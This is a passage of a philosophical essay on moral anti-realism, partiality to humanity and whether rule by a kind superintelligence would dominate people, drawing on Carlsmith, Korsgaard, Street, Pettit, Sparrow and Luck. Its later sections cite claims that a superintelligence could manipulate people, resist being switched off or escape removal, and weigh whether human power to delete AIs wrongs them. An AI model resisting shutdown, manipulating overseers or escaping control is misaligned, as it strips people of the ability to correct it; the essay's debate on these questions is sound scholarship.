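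This works as long as somebody has the concern. If a whole society were indifferent to lonely men, a realist could say that they were all mistaken, while an anti-realist could say only that they were wrong by the standards of people who care. The realist's answer is more satisfying, but that doesn't make it true, and it doesn't show that those of us who care have no good reason to.

*Two Dogmas of LessWrong* complains that readers of LessWrong, a forum for debates about rationality and AI, are very confident that robust moral realism is false, although a large share of philosophers disagree. That seems a fair complaint about Byrnes, who calls anti-realism "a fact of life". But the woman in the waiting room has a reason to stay whether or not realism is true, so she doesn't have to be confident of either view.

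### Whose values?

If things matter only to someone, I seem to be judging rulers by my own values. In *An even deeper atheism*, part of the 2024 series in which he also replied to Lewis, Carlsmith asks how many *humans* would meet that standard. He starts from Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile, so that a future shaped by almost-human values could be worth nothing. If its rulers had all our values except a dislike of boredom, for example, they might replay one perfect experience for ever. If they didn't care about contact with reality, they might put everyone in machines that feed them pleasant illusions.

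Carlsmith reconstructs the reasoning behind this as a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. Let *U* measure how good outcomes are by my values, and let *V* be a slightly inaccurate copy. Everyday options that score well on *V* also tend to score well on *U*. A very powerful optimiser searches a vastly larger range of options for the one with the highest *V*. If *U* and *V* are no longer correlated in that larger range, I learn nothing about an outcome's *U* from knowing that it has the highest possible *V*. I should expect it to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which is worth roughly nothing to me.

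Carlsmith says that this argument is far from airtight, since it needs an account of when and why the correlation fails. But it applies to humans as well as machines. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endless repeated bliss or pleasant illusions, and if they still would be after reflection, Yudkowsky should fear their rule much as he fears a paperclip-maker's. Classical and negative utilitarians read the same blogs and agree about most everyday choices, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians, who care only about preventing suffering, would empty it.

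The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland it doesn't matter which train you take, but after that the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, utilitarians, religious believers and libertarians all approve of giving to charity, but each would dislike the conclusions the others' theories lead to when followed far enough.

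A moral realist has a reason to expect that people would come to agree if they thought for long enough, because there would be moral facts for them all to discover. Yudkowsky says that reality "hits back" at false beliefs but not at odd goals, and he uses this to explain why a machine's goals could drift anywhere as it reflects. Carlsmith asks why this wouldn't apply to people too. Humans share genes, bodies and a lot of upbringing, but how much that would help them agree is an empirical question, and he thinks it would be wishful to assume the answer.

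If I follow this reasoning to the end, I can trust nobody else to rule, not even my future self. Everyone else's values differ a little from mine, so only I can safely rule. But my values might change if I read a book or fall in love, so only the person I am this minute can safely rule. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks plenty of humans would do far better with the universe than a paperclip-maker, and he is wary of judging people, or AIs, by what they would do as all-powerful optimisers. But he argues that anyone who uses this reasoning against machines needs to explain where it stops.

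### Human rule, or rule by people like me

Suppose a woman scores possible futures by her own values, giving 100 to the one she would design herself and 0 to a universe of paperclips. A future under one human dictator chosen at random gets 20, because the dictator might be cruel or love something she finds dull. A future in which humans share power gets 50. A machine trained to want exactly what she wants gets 95.

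These numbers are invented, but their order is plausible, and it is awkward for a defender of human rule because by her own values she should prefer the machine. She might well prefer shared human rule, though, to a machine that wanted exactly what her neighbour wanted. So she prefers rulers who agree with her. That favours humans only when they are more like her than the machine is, and a machine that had learned from her letters might be more like her than most of her relatives are.

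She does have a selfish reason to share power. In a fight among eight billion people to become dictator, her chance of winning is tiny, so the fight is worth about 20 to her and sharing is worth 50. Everyone else can make the same calculation. Many desires also don't conflict, since people mostly care how their own lives go and the universe has plenty of room. But some do, as when one person wants to protect wild nature forever and another sees it as a place where billions of animals suffer and wants it gone. Giving each a galaxy doesn't help, because the second person cares about the animals in the first person's galaxy.

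A bargain like this also protects only those who can bargain. Humans would have the same reason to share power with a machine strong enough to threaten them. But if a few people had machines strong enough to let them ignore everyone else, those few would have no such reason to share power with the rest.

The better answer is that her values probably aren't just about outcomes. Byrnes includes justice among the things he means by "good", along with friendship, beauty and an end to suffering. If the woman thinks other people should have a say in their own future, she won't give 95 to a machine that imposes her wishes on them, however much she likes those wishes. She might give it 10. Most people care to some extent about others having a say, so their own values give them a reason to want shared human rule, even though many of the humans who share it will disagree with them. This reason doesn't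 apply to somebody who doesn't care whether others have a say.

### Partiality to people instead of values

The AI researcher Nina Panickssery opposes replacing humanity because she prefers her own kind. She says this preference is part of her biology and compares it to preferring her family over random people with similar traits. She would rather have our actual descendants spread slowly across the planets than have a well-behaved AI replace them, even if the AI produced more total value.

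Carlsmith's difficulty is hardly a problem for this view. A woman who loves her brother doesn't love him because he shares her values, and she wouldn't swap him for a stranger who agreed with her about everything. In the same way, Panickssery can want the future to belong to people whose opinions she would dislike rather than to a machine that copied her values perfectly, because the machine would not be a descendant.

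Panickssery doesn't claim that her relatives objectively matter more than other people. She concedes that it would be hard to justify giving special weight to her own likeness in a single objective function for everyone to maximise, and that it would be odd to tell other people to prefer her family to theirs. But she expects other people to want the freedom to prefer their own families, and to want the species to continue. So, unlike nostalgebraist's soldier and the men on the other side, people with different attachments can defend the same thing.

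One reader objected that he was also born with a wish to defeat and hurt people who oppose him, and that he works hard to suppress it. Lewis raised much the same objection to instinct. A defender of Panickssery can answer that the wish to hurt people conflicts with other things we care about, such as living in peace, while love of one's family mostly doesn't. The reader replied that his preference for humans does conflict with his other wishes, because he wants as much joy and as many kinds of mind as possible, and a world with no room for sentient AIs would have less of both.

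That exchange seems to describe correctly how an anti-realist has to decide. Being born with a preference doesn't settle whether to keep it, so people have to ask what they would give up by keeping it, judged by everything else they value. For most people, the thought of having no grandchildren would outweigh the thought of some missing digital joy. The reader himself would like a world with both grandchildren and digital joy, which is compatible with refusing to be replaced.

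*Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, by Zhao, gives a reason to doubt that a preference for one's own kind is too untidy to count as a moral view. Many moral philosophers want a theory that fits our intuitions, but they will give up some of those intuitions for a theory that is simple and explains a lot. Zhao argues that the most natural justification for this trade-off assumes moral realism, and that there may be no justification for it if anti-realism is true. In physics, we prefer a simple theory partly because we think it is more likely to be true. If no moral theory describes anything beyond what people value, it is hard to see why people should give up some of what they value for the sake of a simple theory.

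This matters because many people arrive at successionism from the simple theory that only total welfare counts, together with the observation that machines could have more of it. If Zhao is right, an anti-realist who is horrified by the conclusion can give up the theory rather than the horror. But the same reasoning equally protects every other preference that doesn't fit a simple theory, including a preference for one's own nation. Anyone who wants to criticise that preference will have to appeal to something else the nationalist cares about.

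Panickssery's view also supports human survival more clearly than human rule. She reportedly worries that people might lose the right to have unenhanced children. If most people came to think that having an unenhanced child was a kind of abuse, they could take that right away as easily as a machine could. A machine that kept families safe and left them alone might serve her better than such a majority would.

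### Korsgaard's argument from needing reasons

So far, anti-realists' reasons depend on what each of them happens to care about. Christine Korsgaard tries to avoid this dependence without returning to realism. She thinks realists only insist that there are moral facts, which doesn't help someone who doubts that he has to do what morality requires. In the lectures published in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues that anyone who acts for reasons is already committed to valuing humanity. The book also includes replies from Bernard Williams, G. A. Cohen and others.

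Korsgaard says that a reflective creature needs reasons. A nurse at the end of a long shift, for example, may want to go home when a friend has just rung to ask for help. Unlike a tired dog, which would just lie down, she can notice her wish to go home and ask whether it is a good reason to go. Once she has asked, the wish alone can't settle the matter, and she has to decide whether to act on it.

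To decide, the nurse needs a principle for telling which of her impulses to treat as reasons. Korsgaard thinks the nurse gets it from her idea of who she is. The nurse thinks of herself as this woman's friend, so the phone call gives her a reason to go over. Korsgaard calls such a self-conception a practical identity, a description under which people value themselves and find their lives worth living. Being a nurse, a mother or a citizen can be one. People's obligations come from the things they couldn't do and still be who they think they are.

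The nurse could give up any one of these identities, for example by changing jobs or falling out with her friend. But she couldn't give up all of them and still have reasons to do anything. So she has a reason to have *some* practical identity. Korsgaard argues that this reason comes from being a creature that needs reasons in order to act, rather than from being a nurse or a friend. She calls this the nurse's humanity. If the nurse treats any of her other identities as a source of reasons, she is implicitly treating her humanity as valuable, since the others matter to her only because she is human in this sense.

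That argument gets the nurse to value only her own humanity. To extend it to other people's, Korsgaard argues that reasons can't be private. She draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there couldn't be a language only one person could understand, and she thinks that reasons, similarly, can be shared. Suppose a man is tormenting a stranger, who asks how he would like it if someone did that to him. The man can't hear the question as mere noise. If he admits that he would resent it, he thinks that his own humanity would give a tormentor a reason to stop. The stranger is human too, so the man has a reason to stop now.

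If this argument works, it answers nostalgebraist. The soldier's nationality is one of his practical identities, and it can give him reasons only because he values his own humanity. The men on the other side have the same humanity. He may still have to fight them, but he can't think that they and he have nothing to say to each other, or that anything would be permissible for the sake of his country.

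Cohen objected with the case of a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. If obligations come from people's identities, he seems to be obliged to kill when the code requires it. Korsgaard accepts that he has a real obligation of a kind, but says he has a deeper one to stop being a Mafioso, because he couldn't keep that identity if he kept reflecting until he reached his humanity. Her reply works only if reflection has to end there.

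### Street's objection

Sharon Street, who posed the Darwinian dilemma for realists, agrees with Korsgaard that there are no values independent of valuers, and that valuing something brings some commitments with it. If the nurse knows she can't help her friend without leaving the hospital, but sees no reason at all to leave, she isn't really determined to help, even if she says she is. Street thinks these commitments concern how a person's values fit together and don't include any particular value, so we can't infer what someone should value from the mere fact that they value things.

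Her objection applies when the nurse sets aside all her identities at once and asks whether she has a reason to have any. The nurse can question her job by thinking about her friends, and she can question a friendship by thinking about honesty. But if she sets everything aside together, she has no standard left by which any answer could be right or wrong. Korsgaard's answer, "because you are human", looks like a discovery only if the nurse has kept some of the values she was supposed to set aside.

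Street seems to be right about this. Needing something in order to have values is different from valuing it. The nurse can't value anything unless she can breathe, but she needn't value oxygen for its own sake, and the same is true of her ability to reflect. The last step of Korsgaard's argument is also doubtful. A chess player can understand why her opponent wants to take her queen, and even admire the reason, without having any reason to help.

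Philosophers sometimes imagine a perfectly consistent Caligula, who wants above all to torture people and has made no mistake of fact or logic. Street accepts that he would have reason to torture them, though everyone else would have excellent reason to stop him. Korsgaard would say that he is committed to valuing his victims. Perhaps no human being has ever been like this, since real people have many conflicting concerns, but a machine could come much closer. A machine that reflected on its goal of making paperclips might value its ability to reflect only as a means to that goal, and would melt down the part of itself that reflects if this produced more paperclips. Korsgaard would say that the machine was making a mistake, and Street would disagree.

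Some anti-realists compare values to the axioms of geometry. Euclid's axioms seemed to be the only possible ones until mathematicians found that changing one gave a different geometry that was just as consistent. The comparison explains how a machine could reason flawlessly from different values and reach terrible conclusions. But it leaves out conflict, since mathematicians can use both geometries, while a machine built to make paperclips would compete with humans for iron.

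### If Korsgaard is right after all

Korsgaard uses "humanity" to mean only the capacity to step back from an impulse and choose whether to act on it. So even if her argument succeeds, it gives humans no priority over a machine that has this capacity.

Lu suggests that to count as having something like this, a machine would have to work out moral principles for itself, intend to act on them, and revise them when it found that they conflicted. Lu defines these conditions by what a system can do, so the machine wouldn't need to be conscious. For comparison, Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 using enormous searches and human-written rules for judging positions, and few observers thought it had any insight into chess. AlphaGo, however, found Go moves that professionals then began to study, and people readily said that it understood the game.

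Lu thinks current language models still belong with Deep Blue, because they produce moral judgements by predicting the next word and can't derive their own principles. Prediction is a weak reason by Lu's own standard, since it describes how the models work inside and not what they can do. Korsgaard might ask for more than Lu does, because she describes reflection as something a self-conscious creature does from its own point of view. A machine might pass all of Lu's tests without having a point of view.

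If a machine had what Korsgaard calls humanity, humans and the machine would owe each other the respect she argues for. That would reassure anyone afraid that a machine would destroy us in pursuit of its goals, but it can't show that humans should rule the machine.

Street's view lets people put humans first if they still want to after thinking it over, but it treats people who want something else the same way. If Richard Sutton has thought carefully about succession, made no factual mistake, and still feels proud of it, he has reason to welcome it, and Panickssery can't tell him that he is mistaken. She can remind him of other things he may care about, such as the people he knows, and if that fails she can try to outvote him.

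## Rule by a friendly machine and the wrong of domination

Panickssery can outvote Sutton only while votes decide who governs. A machine that nobody could remove might keep holding elections and respecting the results, but only because it chose to. Many people would hate living under such a machine even if it treated them well, and their objection doesn't seem to depend on humans being worth more than machines.

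Republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy, treats this as an objection about freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* credits Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, with doing more than anyone else to develop the idea. In Mounk's interview *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, Pettit explains it with an example the Romans used. A slave outwits his kind, gullible master and does nearly whatever he likes. The Romans said the slave still wasn't free, because he could do these things only while his master allowed it.

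In Pettit's definition, one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make, even if they never do. Power is arbitrary in this sense if the person subject to it has no control over it, so a slave is dominated even if he has learned his master's moods and can predict him quite well. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only with a day's notice, however much she pleads. When Bob refuses her tonight, he interferes with her choice without dominating her, because he is following her instructions. Laws interfere with people too, but Pettit thinks citizens remain free under them if they share control over the government that makes them.

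If people are free as long as nobody interferes with them, as the rival view holds, then a slave becomes freer as he gets better at flattering his master, which is hard to believe. American colonists complained of a similar power in the 1760s, when the British Parliament repealed the stamp tax but declared that it could tax them whenever it liked. Joseph Priestley wrote that a power to take one penny from them was a power to take their last.

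Critics reply that the only bad thing about a kind master is the chance that he will become cruel. Pettit answers that this chance can be lowered in more than one way, and that republicans want to reduce the master's power rather than improve his character. The example of the slave can't quite settle this, because no slaveholder was ever certain to stay kind, and some of our unease about him may just be fear of what he might do later.

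### Sparrow on becoming pets

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if computers took control and we were lucky, they might keep us as pets. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) argues that this would be a disaster however good the owners were. His filing cabinet argument relied on faces and living bodies to separate people from machines, but here he relies only on a difference in power. A superintelligent AI, one far better than humans at nearly everything, could interfere in our choices whenever it wanted, so it would dominate us even if it were friendly.

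Sparrow considers several ways a friendly AI might avoid dominating us. It might interfere only when this was good for us, but it would still be a dictator, even if a benevolent one. It might ask what we wanted and then carry out our decisions, as a civil service does. Sparrow replies that a government has to be "hostage to reason", meaning that it must justify itself to citizens, who can stop it if they aren't convinced, in the last resort by overthrowing it. People who worry about superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any attempt to limit its power, so it would consult us only for as long as it chose to.

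Sparrow says that even if the AI never wanted to harm us, it still could, and our freedom would be safe only if it could not. He doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence. He also thinks that making its motives permanent would be dangerous, because its idea of our interests might be slightly wrong.

Anyone who cooks your dinner could poison you, but you don't feel that the cook is your master, because the police could arrest the cook and you could eat somewhere else. Nobody could arrest the machine, and people would have no alternative to its rule, so Sparrow's point about what the machine could do is more than a quibble.

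He also borrows Pettit's "eyeball test" of whether people can look each other in the eye without reason for fear or deference. People ruled by a superintelligence would have good reason to pander to it, much as dogs and cats try to please whoever feeds them. Sparrow concludes that a real risk of superintelligence is a strong reason to halt the research that might lead to it. He allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets, but thinks we should see that prospect as a threat. His objection also applies to Bernard Williams's benevolent aliens, and to Bentham's Bulldog's handoff once humans could no longer reverse it.

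### Luck's comparison with God

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replaces the friendly AI in this argument with God. We should want to be free, so we shouldn't want anything to dominate us. God would dominate us, because he could interfere in any choice we make and we couldn't control him. So we shouldn't want God to exist. The argument requires only a being at least as powerful, wise and good as the AI, not the God of any particular scripture, and it applies even if this being has never intervened in the world.

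Luck then looks for a difference between God and the AI that would mean God's rule isn't domination, and can't find one. If the AI's kindness doesn't prevent domination, neither does God's. God might ask people's opinion before sending a flood, but they still couldn't remove him from power, and nobody looks him in the eye as an equal. Sparrow wonders whether a machine that was unable to want certain things would really be an agent. Luck points out that a perfectly good God can't want anything immoral, and that people usually still regard God as an agent.

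So anyone who would like God to exist has to reject one of the premises, and Luck suggests giving up the first. Imagine that humans use a friendly AI to invent technologies that slowly corrupt them. To protect their luxury, they decide to attack every civilisation that might one day threaten them. If the AI can't act against human interests, humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. If it can, it stops the attack. The second future is better, even though the AI dominates us. Luck concludes that we should want as much freedom as is compatible with something being able to stop us for the right reasons, and calls this being "optimally free". As an everyday example, Luck cites Anca Gheaus's argument that parents should keep some power to interfere in their children's choices, because removing all of it would deprive the children of care and intimacy.

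The story shows that it can be good for something to have the power to overrule humanity. Republicans can accept this, because the humans in the story are trying to dominate everyone else, and republicans think power should be used to prevent domination. But they would object to a protector that answers to nobody. Ideally, it would answer to everyone its decisions affect, including the aliens. Luck could reply that in this future the humans are corrupt and the aliens have no way of taking part, so an uncontrolled protector is the best option available. That may be so, but it justifies only an emergency guardian, not a machine that also sets taxes and runs the schools.

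A loss that is worth accepting is still a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about parents. Families probably can't do without parents' arbitrary power altogether, but children's rights were still an improvement because they reduced it. By the same reasoning, Luck's second future would be better still if the AI answered to somebody. Luck says that if a friendly AI would be bad, the loss of freedom wouldn't be the reason, provided the AI is the right kind of agent, which Luck is not particularly confident it would be. The examples support only the weaker claim that something else could make up for the loss.

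### What theists can say

Many believers think God's rule takes nothing from them that they should want to keep, so they don't see it as a loss that other benefits make up for. If they are right, lack of control isn't bad in itself, and they need some other reason to object to rule by a kind machine. Atheists can accept Luck's unwelcome conclusion. The Marginalia Review's *No Gods, No Masters* describes the atheist view of God as one more master to topple. So although theists are supposed to have the best reasons to oppose machine rule, they have more to explain than atheists do if they raise this objection.

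They could say that God has a right to rule because he made us. *Divine authority as divine parenthood* (Hadsell 2024) argues that God has a parent's duties towards us because he caused us to exist, and that he can fulfil them only if he has the authority to give us commands that make us holy. No machine made humanity, so no machine could claim this right.

Swan (2026), in *How does God relate to mature rational agents?*, objects that parents lose most of their authority as their children grow up. They can plead with an adult daughter not to make a disastrous investment, but they can't order her home by nine. He thinks God has authority over adults who have agreed to it, as the Israelites did in Exodus when they accepted the terms Moses brought them at Sinai. Later generations renewed the agreement. Swan concludes that most people aren't under God's comprehensive authority, because they have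 never entered a covenant with him.

His view respects people's ability to run their own lives, but a machine could acquire authority in the same way if people voted for it. An agreement also doesn't remove domination. Pettit tells Mounk that a contract somebody signed five years ago doesn't excuse a relationship in which one side now has the other in its power. The covenant may give God a right to command the Israelites without giving them any means of stopping him.

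God's perfect goodness seems a more promising answer. A good God can't wrong anyone, while a machine is good only if its training went well and nothing has changed it since. That difference is serious, but it reduces the complaint about machine rule to one about risk. If engineers could prove that a machine would stay good forever, theists who gave this answer would have no objection left. They would also be agreeing with Pettit's critics that a perfectly safe master takes no freedom away. And goodness towards everyone doesn't guarantee that nothing terrible will happen to a particular person. Luck mentions Job, whose children die with God's involvement and without Job having any say.

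Other Christians have accepted that God is a master and used this to argue against having any other master. According to *How many slaves does God have*, the abolitionist David Walker argued that slavery among humans is inherently wrong because everyone is already a slave of God. If people belong to God, a machine can't own them, however kind it is. This seems the best answer for a theist who wants to oppose machine rule, because it doesn't require showing that people are free under God. But it rules out human masters too, so it doesn't favour human rule as such.

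There is also a practical difference that requires no theory of God's authority, which is that people can decide whether to build a superintelligence but not whether God exists. A believer could admit that having a master is a loss, accept the one he thinks he has, and still see no reason to make another.

### Four ways of being ruled

If Pettit is right about domination, what matters is whether people can contest a ruler's decisions and get rid of it, not whether the ruler is human.

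| Arrangement | Can people contest decisions? | Can people remove the ruler? | Does the ruler dominate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human dictator | Only if he permits it | Not without a revolt | Yes |
| A working democracy | Yes, through courts, votes and public debate | Yes, by voting | Much less, though a majority may still dominate a minority |
| A kind machine that nobody can remove | Only if it permits it | No | Yes |
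| A machine whose decisions people can overturn | Yes | Yes | No, as long as they really have the power to do it |

The dictator and the kind machine both dominate, but they aren't equally bad. The people under the machine may be healthier and safer, and a slave would sensibly prefer a kind master to a cruel one. Republican freedom is only one good among others, and republicans haven't settled how much weight it should have relative to the others. But the dictator will die one day, and until then he needs soldiers who are willing to shoot, while the machine needs nobody's help. Since domination comes in degrees, the machine might dominate people more thoroughly than the dictator even while treating them better.

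A dictator with obedient machines wouldn't need willing soldiers. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that if a few people controlled an aligned AI strong enough to dominate humanity, they could take control of everyone else in whatever way they preferred. Even the limits that developers build into an AI system can be a form of power over its users. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) says that the AI is only the means of any such coercion, and that the potential coercers are the people who decide how to align it. So the public may have no way to remove a machine's owners, even if the machine itself looks kind and removable.

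The last row of the table is the hardest to achieve. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that a legal right to override a superintelligence means little if people can't use it. Politicians can oversee central banks that know more than they do because they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's officials, replace them and change its mandate. But people might not be able to tell when a superintelligence had made a mistake. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) adds that it might manipulate them into complying. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it a fallacy that we could simply switch the machine off, because almost any aim it had would give it a reason to prevent that.

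People could also lose control without trickery. Suppose a city lets a machine run its water supply. When the machine raises charges too far, residents complain, the council reverses the decision, and engineers run the pumps by hand until the council and the machine agree on a new tariff. The machine does so well that the council puts it in charge of the power stations and then the hospitals. Twenty years later the council still has the same legal right to overrule the machine, but nobody remembers how the pumps work, so using that right would leave the city without water. Rost describes this kind of drift, in which every step has democratic approval but together the steps take away the ability to go back.

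So a republican has a good reason to prefer democracy to rule by a superintelligence. People are similar enough in ability to overthrow human rulers, but they probably couldn't overthrow a superintelligence. This reason depends on the gap in power, so it would apply equally to rule by humans who had made themselves vastly cleverer than everyone else. It wouldn't apply to a machine of modest ability that the council really could switch off.

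### Why it is wrong to have a master

Sparrow assumes that being a pet is degrading for humans. Few people think it degrades a dog, although a dog's owner has nearly complete power over it. So something about humans must explain the difference, most naturally that adults can plan their own lives and argue about how others govern them. But then the wrong of domination depends on a capacity, which raises the usual difficulties. The woman with dementia can't contest anything, so someone else has to do it for her. A machine that could plan its own life would also have the same complaint against a master as we do.

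Pettit partly avoids the question by arguing that political theories work best when they focus on very few values, and that promoting non-domination helps people meet a wide range of needs. That gives a government a sensible reason to care about non-domination, but it doesn't explain what would be wrong with a master who met all those needs himself.

An anti-realist can say that people hate being at someone else's mercy, and that this gives them a good reason to avoid it. I think that is enough to justify most people's resistance to a kind machine, and if it is, step 1 of the grounding argument is false. But not everyone hates the idea. Luck quotes Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak as saying, "We want to be the family pet". An anti-realist can't tell him he is mistaken, just as Panickssery can't tell Sutton he is. A realist or a theist might be able to, by arguing that even a contented pet has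 lost something a person should have. The anti-realist can still object to the word "we", because Wozniak may want an owner for himself, but a superintelligence would own everyone else too, including the people who had voted against it.

### Whether humans may be the masters

The best form of machine rule seems to be one in which people can overturn the machine's decisions, but only from the human point of view. *The Veto Variable* (2026) observes that a veto that people can use at any time and for any reason gives them arbitrary power over the machine. This would wrong the machine if it were the kind of being that ought not to have a master, a question the paper leaves open. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* argues that a being's claim to freedom should depend on what kind of mind it has, not on whether it is biological. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument on behalf of humans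 will find it hard to disagree.

Such machines would be in the position of the American colonists. Humans might leave them alone for years, and even be fond of them, while keeping the right to rewrite or delete them at will. The humans would be free under their shared rule, but they would dominate the machines. Theists who say makers have a right to rule what they make could defend this arrangement, but Swan's objection about grown-up children would apply to any machine that had become a mature rational agent.

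Part of the problem could be solved by treating machines as we treat elected judges. Voters can remove a judge without dominating her, because she had no right to the job and keeps her other rights when she loses it. Similarly, people could keep the power to overturn a machine's decisions and dismiss it from office, but give up the power to delete it on a whim. The machine might even be able to appeal to a court. *Digital Domination* (2025) explains Pettit's term "antipower" as the ability to exercise reciprocal power over those who govern you, and in principle humans and machines could both have some.

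This works only if a dismissed machine stays dismissed. A judge who loses an election leaves office, but a superintelligence might be able to take its office back. If it could, people would be safe only with the power to switch it off whenever they became worried. One side would then be at the other's mercy. Sparrow sees "a profound tension between AI's freedom and our own", and if the machine has moral status, giving it a court of appeal would not remove that tension.
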